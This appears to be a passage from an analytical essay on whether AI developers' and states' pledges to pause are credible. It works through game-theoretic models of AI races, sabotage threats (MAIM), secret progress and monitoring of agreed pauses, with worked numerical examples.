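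The second result is less secure. Only about 2 per cent of the disputes, roughly fifteen cases, began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness, and the effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. Leaders whom journalists call mad may also differ from others in ways she did not control for.

Experiments can avoid that last problem by varying the description of an imaginary leader. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found clearer support for the theory than most earlier work had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries, but it also brought significant disadvantages at home that could undermine the strategy. Survey respondents, however, don't have to deal with the leader after the crisis.

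Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, argue that madman behaviour doesn't work. In *Do madman tactics work?*, published by the MIT Center for International Studies, Seitz attributes this to problems of signalling, credibility and reassurance. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, apply the argument to the Trump administration's "strategic uncertainty", which they think is unlikely to produce better deals. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that unpredictability loses its power to coerce once repetition leads people to expect it. Its examples are American pressure on Iran, which included strikes with no clear limit, and threats over Greenland, which strained NATO without making an ally comply. These cases fit McManus's results better than Nixon's theory, though two recent cases can't settle the matter.

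### Why doubt strengthens a threat and weakens an assurance

McManus says in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk she gave, that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but commitments to peace harder to believe. She thinks this second effect is the main problem with seeming mad. If giving in won't keep an enemy safe, it may as well resist. Her crisis data support this explanation, since a strong reputation for madness did more harm when the leader's country was the more powerful of the two, but her deterrence data don't show the same pattern.

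In the two calculations above, a threat with a large enough penalty worked at a probability just above 5 per cent, but an assurance with *w* = 1 and *l* = 4 works only if the rival thinks it at least 80 per cent likely to be true. Higher stakes widen the gap. If the rival would lose 99 by trusting wrongly, the assurance has to be 99 per cent reliable, whereas doubling the loss from the disaster lets a threat work at 2.5 per cent. If a leader is deliberately unpredictable and others think him equally likely to act or not, his threats are far more credible than they need to be, but his promises are not nearly credible enough to work.

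*AI Arms and Influence (2026)* had language models play the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In the open-ended games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 consistently signalled and showed restraint, so it earned credibility for being passive rather than for its threats. The behaviour of language models is weak evidence about governments, but this result illustrates the choice a player faces when it wants others both to trust its promises and to fear its threats.

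Most pause pledges are assurances, so vagueness usually weakens them. Suppose a developer says it will pause if the risks become unacceptable, but doesn't say what it would count as unacceptable. Even if the developer is sincere and just hasn't worked out the details, its rival may reasonably put the chance of a pause in a given situation at 50 per cent, well short of the 80 per cent needed above.

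But in the game of chicken from the Hold and Release table, some doubt about the pledge can help persuade the rival to hold. If the rival thinks the pledger will hold with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from holding and 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 from releasing, so it holds only if *p* is below one half. A firm pledge would therefore lead it to release. If it thinks the pledge is only 40 per cent likely to be kept, it expects 1.2 from holding and 0.8 from releasing, so it holds. In the stag hunt, the same 40 per cent would lead it to release. Whether a developer should make its pledge precise therefore depends on which game its rival thinks they are playing.

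Vagueness has other advantages. A rival that knows exactly when a developer will stop, and for how long, can plan to overtake it during the pause. A precise threshold may also turn out to measure the wrong danger, and it encourages others to go right up to the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. Rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often use loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

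These examples suit threats better than promises. The generals' warning only has to worry an attacker. The word "reasonable" works in law because an independent judge decides what it means, but a developer usually interprets its own pledge. The developer could get some of both advantages by naming a few test results that would always trigger a pause, which rivals could rely on, and leaving its response to other dangers open.

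### Warnings that look like bluffs

Rivals may also suspect that a warning is meant to slow them down, as in the earlier example of the honest developer and its alarms. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 met the same suspicion.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, studies this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private system that produces evidence about risk, and then decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

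The model's first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. The laboratories are so afraid of losing their place in the race that they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

An invented example shows how such a trap could arise. A laboratory loses 2 by undertaking a safety project, and 100 if it has an accident that the project would have prevented. It loses another 18 if it undertakes the project alone and falls behind its competitor, but gains nothing extra by getting ahead. Each laboratory is therefore willing to act once the risk of an accident exceeds 2 per cent if it expects the other to act too, but only above 20 per cent if it expects to act alone. If both expect to act alone, a believable warning of a 10 per cent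 risk moves neither, though each would act if it were sure of the other.

The second result concerns selective disclosure. A laboratory may show a rival only its most alarming evidence in the hope of a faster response, but this can undermine trust in all the evidence the two share. Suppose the rival starts out thinking a system is 10 per cent likely to be dangerous. A test gives an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the laboratory ran one test and reported an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to 47 per cent. Suppose instead that the laboratory might have run ten independent tests and shown only an alarming one. A safe system would produce at least one alarm 65 per cent of the time, so even a genuine alarm should raise the rival's estimate to only 15 per cent.

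A developer that wants others to believe its warnings could therefore commit to a fixed set of tests in advance and publish every result. The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. This is a problem for a developer with a large lead, because it may be both the first to find a danger and the one whose rivals are least able to check.

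A limited but public AI disaster, or "warning shot", may do less to frighten developers into cooperating than some people expect, even though nobody could mistake it for a bluff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* models a winner-takes-all race and predicts that such a disaster would have little effect unless it changed what the players stood to gain and lose, for example by leading regulators to impose liability. Developers in that race may come to believe in the danger but still be more afraid of losing.

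### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

A government that doesn't believe a rival's promise of restraint might threaten to enforce it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, states could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

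Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the motive and the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use a superintelligent system only for peaceful purposes. Advanced AI development also depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, on poorly protected laboratories and on fragile supply chains for chips.

But the threat has to be believable, and sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States might also mistake a genuine Chinese threat for a bluff.

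An example with invented numbers shows how rarely such a threat could be credible. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 60 per cent chance of leading to domination, which would cost China 100. An attack with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project would then save China 30 on average. If a war would cost China 1,000, the attack is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than 3 percentage points. Covert sabotage may meet that condition, but it is also less likely to stop the project. Threats of attacks near the bottom of the ladder are therefore the most believable, but the target is also most likely to survive those attacks.

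MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible.

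The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the research organisation RAND. It argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to give up. If dominance is worth 100 and the programme costs 10, a state will try unless it thinks sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. The saboteur could also attack targets unrelated to AI to increase the state's losses, but MIRI thinks this would make escalation much more dangerous.

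Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage can be useful even against a state that won't give up. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that a state would persist if it expected a determined response. The first argument is more persuasive because it requires only that sabotage slow a rival down.

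The two sides also disagree about what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, in which many AI systems do AI research without human help. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. MIRI answers that it might happen too quickly, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Outsiders may not see the steps at all, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier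 to watch.

As Hendrycks and Khoja say, a deliberately ambiguous line can deter a rival from extreme projects. But the rival also needs to know that it will be safe if it doesn't cross the line. If ordinary progress might provoke an attack, the rival has a reason to hide and protect its work, which makes later violations harder to detect. The threat again depends on an assurance, here a promise not to attack projects that comply.

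If sabotage did work, it could make pledges easier to accept, because a state that could cripple a cheating rival's project would lose less by trusting a false promise. Suppose the state gains 1 from trusting a true promise. If sabotage cut its loss from trusting a false one from 4 to 1, the share of bluffs it could tolerate would rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

Mazarr and Mueller, who both worked on the RAND commentary, have each suggested ways to gain a similar benefit without the threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to reduce the danger of an all-out race. In their view, states enter such a race because they expect the first to succeed to gain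 an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that could survive coming second would also lose less by trusting a false pledge, and it would not have to persuade anyone that it was willing to risk a war.

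## When pausing first is in a developer's own interest

A promise to hold back needs no reputation, deposit or threat behind it if the developer would hold back anyway. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. According to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the earlier paper examines how the teams' research ability, hostility to one another and uncertainty about each other affect the risk of disaster.

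In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. That month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked under what conditions two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

### A race against safety research

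In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold below which development is safe. If the more advanced firm goes above this threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits may strike at any time, and the risk can increase the further the firm goes. Until a disaster strikes, a firm's profit grows at rate *a* as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate *b* as its rival's does, where *a* is larger than *b*.

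Suppose the two firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *a* − *b*. If both advance only as fast as safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profit grows at *g*(*a* − *b*), but no disaster can happen. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to each firm's profit growth but risks disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarize that risk as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), racing is better for both firms and they can't sustain pacing.

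A firm gives up more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down along with its rival. If the rival races whatever the firm does, the rival's progress cuts into the firm's profit at the same rate, so the firm gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of growth by slowing. A leading firm gains by slowing first against such a rival only if the effective hazard is higher than (1 − *g*)*a*. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, this limit is 1, compared with 0.5 when the rival slows too.

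| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Does it pay the leader to slow first? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Only if the rival is likely enough to follow |
| Above 1 | Pacing; racing by everyone in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium | Yes, for a while, even if the rival keeps racing |

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research until the rival draws level, and both then race, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, so slowing reduces its earnings by about 1.5 per cent.

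But if the rival also slows once it draws level, the same move earns the leader about 0.370. So the leader does better to slow first if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to follow, provided it can tell at once whether the rival has done so. In the stag hunt from the Hold and Release game, a developer needed to be 50 per cent sure of its rival. The leader risks much less here because it can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival hasn't slowed.

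Only the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm's system. If the follower pauses, the leader's system is as dangerous as before. In the model, the follower therefore races until it catches up, even when both firms will pace afterwards.

Systems already above the threshold also stay dangerous during a pause, until safety research catches up with them. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, two firms that are level in the race do better to pause together only if they stop within about an eighth of a time unit of passing the threshold. The window is this short partly because the example assumes very impatient firms, which value a payoff one time unit away at 5 per cent of the same payoff now. Halving their discount rate more than doubles the window.

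A leader that has passed the threshold may even race a little further before it pauses, because its lead starts to shrink only once it stops. So a rival that sees a burst of progress just before a promised pause can't conclude that the promise was false.

A fast-growing company would slow first only if it thought the risk of disaster was high. Suppose a leader's profit would be 50 per cent higher after a year of racing than after a year of pacing, with its rival racing in both cases. The leader would slow first only if it put the chance of disaster in that year above one third, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The model counts only the firm's own lost profits, so a developer that also cared about harm to others would slow at a lower risk.

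Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 1/2 to 3/4 halves both limits, to 0.25 and 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh find that higher risk and greater patience also favour pacing. But if the risk rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

The firms in these results respond only to their current positions and ignore each other's past conduct. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a harsher strategy, in which both firms race forever once either stops pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this threat can sustain permanent pacing only when the firms do better pacing together than racing together, so it does not lower the 0.5 limit in the example.

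### Progress that rivals can't see

So far each firm has been able to see its rival's capability immediately, but AI companies often have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until the firm deploys the model, rivals can't see it and it creates no profit or risk.

A firm that secretly speeds up can now race for the whole lag before its rival, which is still pacing, finds out. By then the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. The rival can start racing too, but it can't catch up because both firms are then developing at full speed.

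If the effective hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails at any lag. Above the upper limit, pacing can last at any lag, because neither firm would gain by racing even in secret. Between the limits, pacing can last only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above, that maximum is about 0.61 time units at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, because pacing is then barely better than racing and even a small secret lead is worth having. The units are arbitrary, so neither figure can be converted into months.

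Two firms that start level can also end up racing, whatever the lag or the hazard. Neither can reduce the risk by slowing alone, because the other would still advance the frontier.

These results give a developer a selfish reason to be open, because its rival will keep pacing only if it can see the developer's unreleased work as well as its products. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems.

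### If a firm that stops can never restart

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

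This paper, dated July 2026, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. The danger also differs in that it comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both firms stop. After stopping, they keep earning money from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race at or before the point where a firm whose rival has stopped would no longer gain enough profit from further progress to justify the risk. Stopping first at that point is in a firm's own interest because its rival will see it stop, have no reason to continue, and stop too.

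A delay in noticing the stop weakens this reasoning. While the firm waits for its rival to notice, its technology stands still, the rival's improves, and the danger continues. In the paper's example, the hazard is 1, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.25 and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. Stopping first against a rival that races until it notices is worthwhile only if the rate at which rivals detect a stop is above

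*ra*/(hazard − *a* + *b*) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

This corresponds to an average delay of 15 time units. The firms eventually stop in every equilibrium if news travels faster than that, but if it travels more slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which they race forever.

A delay of 15 units is very long, since with a hazard of 1, disaster strikes after an average of one unit of racing. The firm can tolerate this delay because racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times its current rate of profit, while stopping together is worth 10 times that rate, so even a small chance that the rival notices in time is valuable.

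Even when detection is fast, each firm would rather stop second, because it gains slightly better technology before following its rival. The race can therefore continue past the point where it should have ended. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay, since a shorter delay leaves less to gain by stopping second.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* considers rivals that may miss a developer's secret progress, while *Racing to Ruin* considers rivals that may not notice when a developer has genuinely stopped. A public announcement would help rivals recognize the stop sooner only if they believed it, and the developer could make it more credible by giving them evidence that its training runs had ended.

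### A rival that might never stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would keep going even if stopping were plainly better for both. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that each firm has some chance of being a "crazy type" that never stops, and is otherwise rational. They borrow the idea from Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, but here the doubt does harm, because two rational firms can keep racing until disaster if the chance that a rival never stops is large enough.

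With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two time units, the outcome depends on trust as follows.

| Probability that the rival is rational | What happens between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They race for ever in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once, or race for ever |
| Above about 17% | They may still stop at once, and the chance that they race for ever has an upper limit |

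The upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls quickly as trust grows. It is about 4 per cent if each firm thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to be rational.

The firms need so little trust because racing is very dangerous in this example. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle range disappears and they race for ever in every equilibrium unless each thinks the other is at least 38 per cent likely to be rational. Developers' beliefs about each other therefore matter much more when they think the danger is moderate.

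Faster detection can at first make firms less willing to stop, before further improvement makes them willing again. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is just over 8 per cent likely to be rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, neither ever stops, because each would rather wait to confirm that the other has stopped first. Below 0.56 units, a rational rival responds so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an informal understanding between two wary developers unless trust also increased.

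This is the closest formal link between reputation and a pause. In the two-unit example, stopping never makes sense for a rival that sees a 5 per cent chance that the developer is willing to stop when the rival does. If the developer's past conduct raised that estimate to 20 per cent, even stopping first could be in the rival's interest. To earn this trust, the developer would only have to show that willingness, not that it would keep every promise whatever the temptation. But the model takes each firm's initial trust as given and doesn't show how a firm could build it.

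Fudenberg and Koh also warn that the proof of a definite stopping point would fail if firms could restart. Threats to resume could prolong the race or help the firms agree to stop earlier. A company that halts a training run can usually start another, so the exact thresholds fit a permanent stop better than a pause.

The results also change if the danger continues after the firms stop. A firm then compares its profit growth rate with the hazard that further progress would add, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. Suppose profit grows at a rate of 0.5, the discount rate is 0.1 and further progress would add 0.3 to the hazard. If the existing hazard is 0.2, the ratio is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1, which exceeds the growth rate, so the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 0.9, the ratio is only 0.3, and the firm continues because it has less future to protect by stopping.

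### Why other models reach different answers

Abraham and colleagues at RAND find no case for pausing first. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Exactly one country builds AGI and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. A country that develops at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of building AGI, where *x* is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

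A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 24 if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 24 and a coordination game like the stag hunt if *c* is above 24.

A country whose rival accelerates gains nothing by holding back, whatever the value of *c*, because it bears the whole cost either way. Holding back only lowers its chance of coming first from 50 to 20 per cent. The RAND report acknowledges that its conclusions could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example, holding back alone would be worthwhile if the second country's acceleration added more than 24 to the cost.

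The report also considers countries that choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until AGI arrives. They can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach, provided AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and joint restraint is more profitable in the meantime than joint acceleration. Restraint may not be more profitable, though, since companies that develop faster usually have better products to sell.

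Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more optimistic about a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Their preprint models two states that each decide once whether to race or pause. Pausing here means developing more slowly and with full precautions, so a state that pauses can still win. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both, while a state that wins after pausing causes none.

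A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. A state's choice then depends on how much harm it thinks a catastrophe would do. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large that harm must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before the state will pause.

| Position of the state | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
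| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, in a less predictable race | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | Always | 1.4 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

For evenly matched states, a cost between 1.6 and 8.9 produces a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds are lower when the race is less predictable, because racing while the rival pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent, rather than to 82.

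A leader has much more reason to pause first. Once the cost exceeds 1.4, it pauses even if the laggard races. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard exploits this by racing, which the paper calls Subversion. Above 3.6, the laggard's best response to the leader's pause is to pause too. In that range, a one-sided promise by the leader is believable and effective without any agreement or penalty.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states may be moving towards such a range, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show growing concern among researchers and the public, but they are much weaker evidence that any government would consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues themselves think competition still dominates. A government that thought the chance of catastrophe was well below 15 per cent would also have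 to recalculate its limits.

An older paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models what happens when developers can agree to face sanctions. The simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategies do best. An unsafe developer works faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A safe developer pays for precautions and loses the final prize when competing against an unsafe rival.

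When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, safe conduct spreads on its own only if the risk of disaster is above about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct tends to spread. Below 33 per cent, developers as a group do better in the model by taking the risk, so punishing everyone who takes it would hold back useful innovation.

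Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and either the other developer or an outside institution can slow down a developer that breaks it. Developers that openly refuse to commit aren't punished. In much of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to keep the commitment, punish partners who break it, and work unsafely with anyone who refuses to commit. When punishment is effective and puts little burden on whoever imposes it, more developers act safely where safety is needed, and some still openly take risks where the risk is low. When punishment works badly, some developers make the commitment and then break it.

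These commitments succeed because a partner has agreed to them and breaking them carries a penalty, neither of which is true of a unilateral pledge. They still suggest that a developer should be free to refuse a pledge openly, since rivals can then tell an honest refusal from a broken promise.

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a developer achieves by holding back alone.

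| Model | Who loses in a disaster | Effect of holding back while the rival races | When this pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, reversible pause | Both firms | A leader limits the danger until its rival catches up | When the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*a* |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stop | Both firms | None until the rival notices and stops | When the rival is likely enough to notice and follow |
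| Abraham and colleagues | Both countries | None | Never |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both states | The state removes the danger if it still wins | When a catastrophe would be costly enough |
| Han and colleagues, without sanctions | Only the risk-taker | The developer avoids the risk but loses the prize | Only when disaster is almost certain |

A rival therefore needs to know whether the pledger is ahead and whether the pledger's own system is the main source of danger before deciding which model fits the pledge. The case for pausing first is strongest for a clear leader and weaker when several companies are nearly level, because another company would soon push the frontier forward.

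All five models also assume that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose instead that a leader puts the effective hazard at 1.2 and its rival puts it at 0.4, with limits of 0.5 and 1 as before. The leader has good reason to slow first, and the rival can believe that it intends to. But the rival thinks racing is better for both of them, so it keeps racing after it catches up. The leader can then no longer reduce the danger by holding back, and it is better off racing again. If the rival starts 0.1 behind and safety research advances at half speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units and should expect the pause to end at about that time.

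## Whether rivals can see that a promise is being kept

A pause can persuade a rival to follow only if the rival notices it. A developer that secretly resumes work may gain months before anyone finds out. How soon rivals find out depends on what the developer promised, because outsiders can observe only some parts of AI development.

Releases are the easiest to watch, since a competitor can usually buy access to a new system and test it the same day. Outsiders can also estimate how many AI chips a company has from sales figures, and how much power its data centres use from satellite images and planning documents. But these estimates only show what the company is able to do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer all use the same chips. A data centre running at full power during a promised pause may be answering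 customers' questions or training the next model. Unless an insider tells them, outsiders can't know about training runs, the staff's use of unreleased models, or finished models the company has shelved.

In November 2026, Anthropic made two promises that outsiders cannot easily check. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. It also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research to make the next one more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the commentator's newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. But it accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned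 a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The 14-day rule has no similar support, and Anthropic decides which research counts as exempt safety work.

A promise not to deploy a system is easier to check than a promise not to train one, because a developer normally profits from deployment by letting other people use the system. A developer that breaks a promise not to train can keep the result to itself. In the earlier example of a secure relationship, a developer would keep its promise as long as the one-time gain from breaking it was no more than nine times the yearly value of its rivals' trust. If rivals would discover only one breach in four, that limit falls to 2.25 times.

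A promise not to deploy a system also has gaps. The developer might give the system to a few selected customers or to its government, or release a smaller model trained on the withheld system's answers. It can also use the system in its own research. Fudenberg and Koh's result on deployment lags shows that secret progress of this kind can be enough to make mutual restraint collapse.

### How noise wears away a false reputation

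Rivals who can't see a breach may still notice hints of one, such as a leak or a surprising jump in a new model's abilities. Unreliable hints like these are behind the earlier result that an undeserved reputation is only temporary. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved it in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) under these main conditions:

- No single hint proves a breach, because each can also appear when the player keeps its word.
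- Over a long period, the pattern of hints still differs between kept and broken promises.
- Everyone sees the same hints, so the player knows what others believe about it.
- The player would gain in any one round by breaking a promise that others rely on.
- The player's type never changes.

The proof starts by supposing that an opportunist keeps a good reputation for ever. Observers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule must eventually settle on some probability that the player is committed. If that probability is above zero, they can no longer use new hints to tell the types apart, so they must expect an opportunist to act just like a committed player. They therefore rely on its promises and attribute an occasional bad hint to chance. The opportunist knows this, so it can break a promise with almost no harm to its reputation. Once it starts doing so, it no longer acts like a committed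 player and new hints lower the probability again, so the probability can settle only at zero.

The fourth condition excludes the stag hunt, in which a developer does best by holding back if its rival does. The result also changes if observation is perfect, because a single breach then reveals an opportunist, as in the chain-store model.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the process takes. Suppose a bad hint appears in 5 per cent of the quarters in which a developer keeps its promise and in 50 per cent of those in which it doesn't. Rivals start out 90 per cent sure that the developer is committed, and they know how often an opportunist would cheat. If an opportunist cheats every other quarter, rivals' confidence in it would typically fall to 50 per cent in about two years. If it cheats in one quarter in ten, the fall would take about 32 years, which could easily be longer than the race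 to build advanced AI.

### How long a rival has to react

Detecting cheating is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan calculates how much time a country would have to respond during an agreed pause between two countries. Like the countries in such a pause, a developer or state that promises on its own to hold back for as long as its rival does relies on the threat of restarting if the rival cheats.

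In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader, and both agree to stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly kept working on capabilities from the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is twice its lag because most of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and fewer remain as it gets closer.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that started 12 months into the pause would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after 24 months would need only 5.7. The leader's visible advantage stays the same, but the later a secret programme starts, the less time the leader has to react.

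| Outcome for a country in Gan's main example | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time (a breakout) | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

The two countries pay for monitoring that may uncover a secret advance at any time. If one country cheats and the other finds out in time, the other restarts and both end up racing, so the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery, cheating yields 2.5 on average, the same as pausing. Monitoring can deter cheating even if about two attempts in three would succeed.

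Each country values cooperation at 1.5 more than racing, which limits what it will spend on monitoring. At the baseline cost, the most monitoring either country will pay for gives a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Even on the first day of the pause, a 90 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country will pay for.

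The follower must also believe that the leader would restart after catching it. Selten's test applies here, because the leader must then choose between a dangerous race and letting the follower go ahead. In the main example, a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 20 per cent if only the follower advances. By restarting, the leader regains a half share of strategic control, worth 2 if it survives, or 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. It also bears development costs of 0.6 and adds 20 percentage points to the risk of losing everything else it values, which is worth 1. The expected loss is therefore 0.8, less than the gain of 1.2, so the leader restarts.

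Those risks are much lower than in the scenario behind Gan's model, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, with the other values unchanged, recovering control is worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the development cost alone. The leader would therefore rather wait than restart. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

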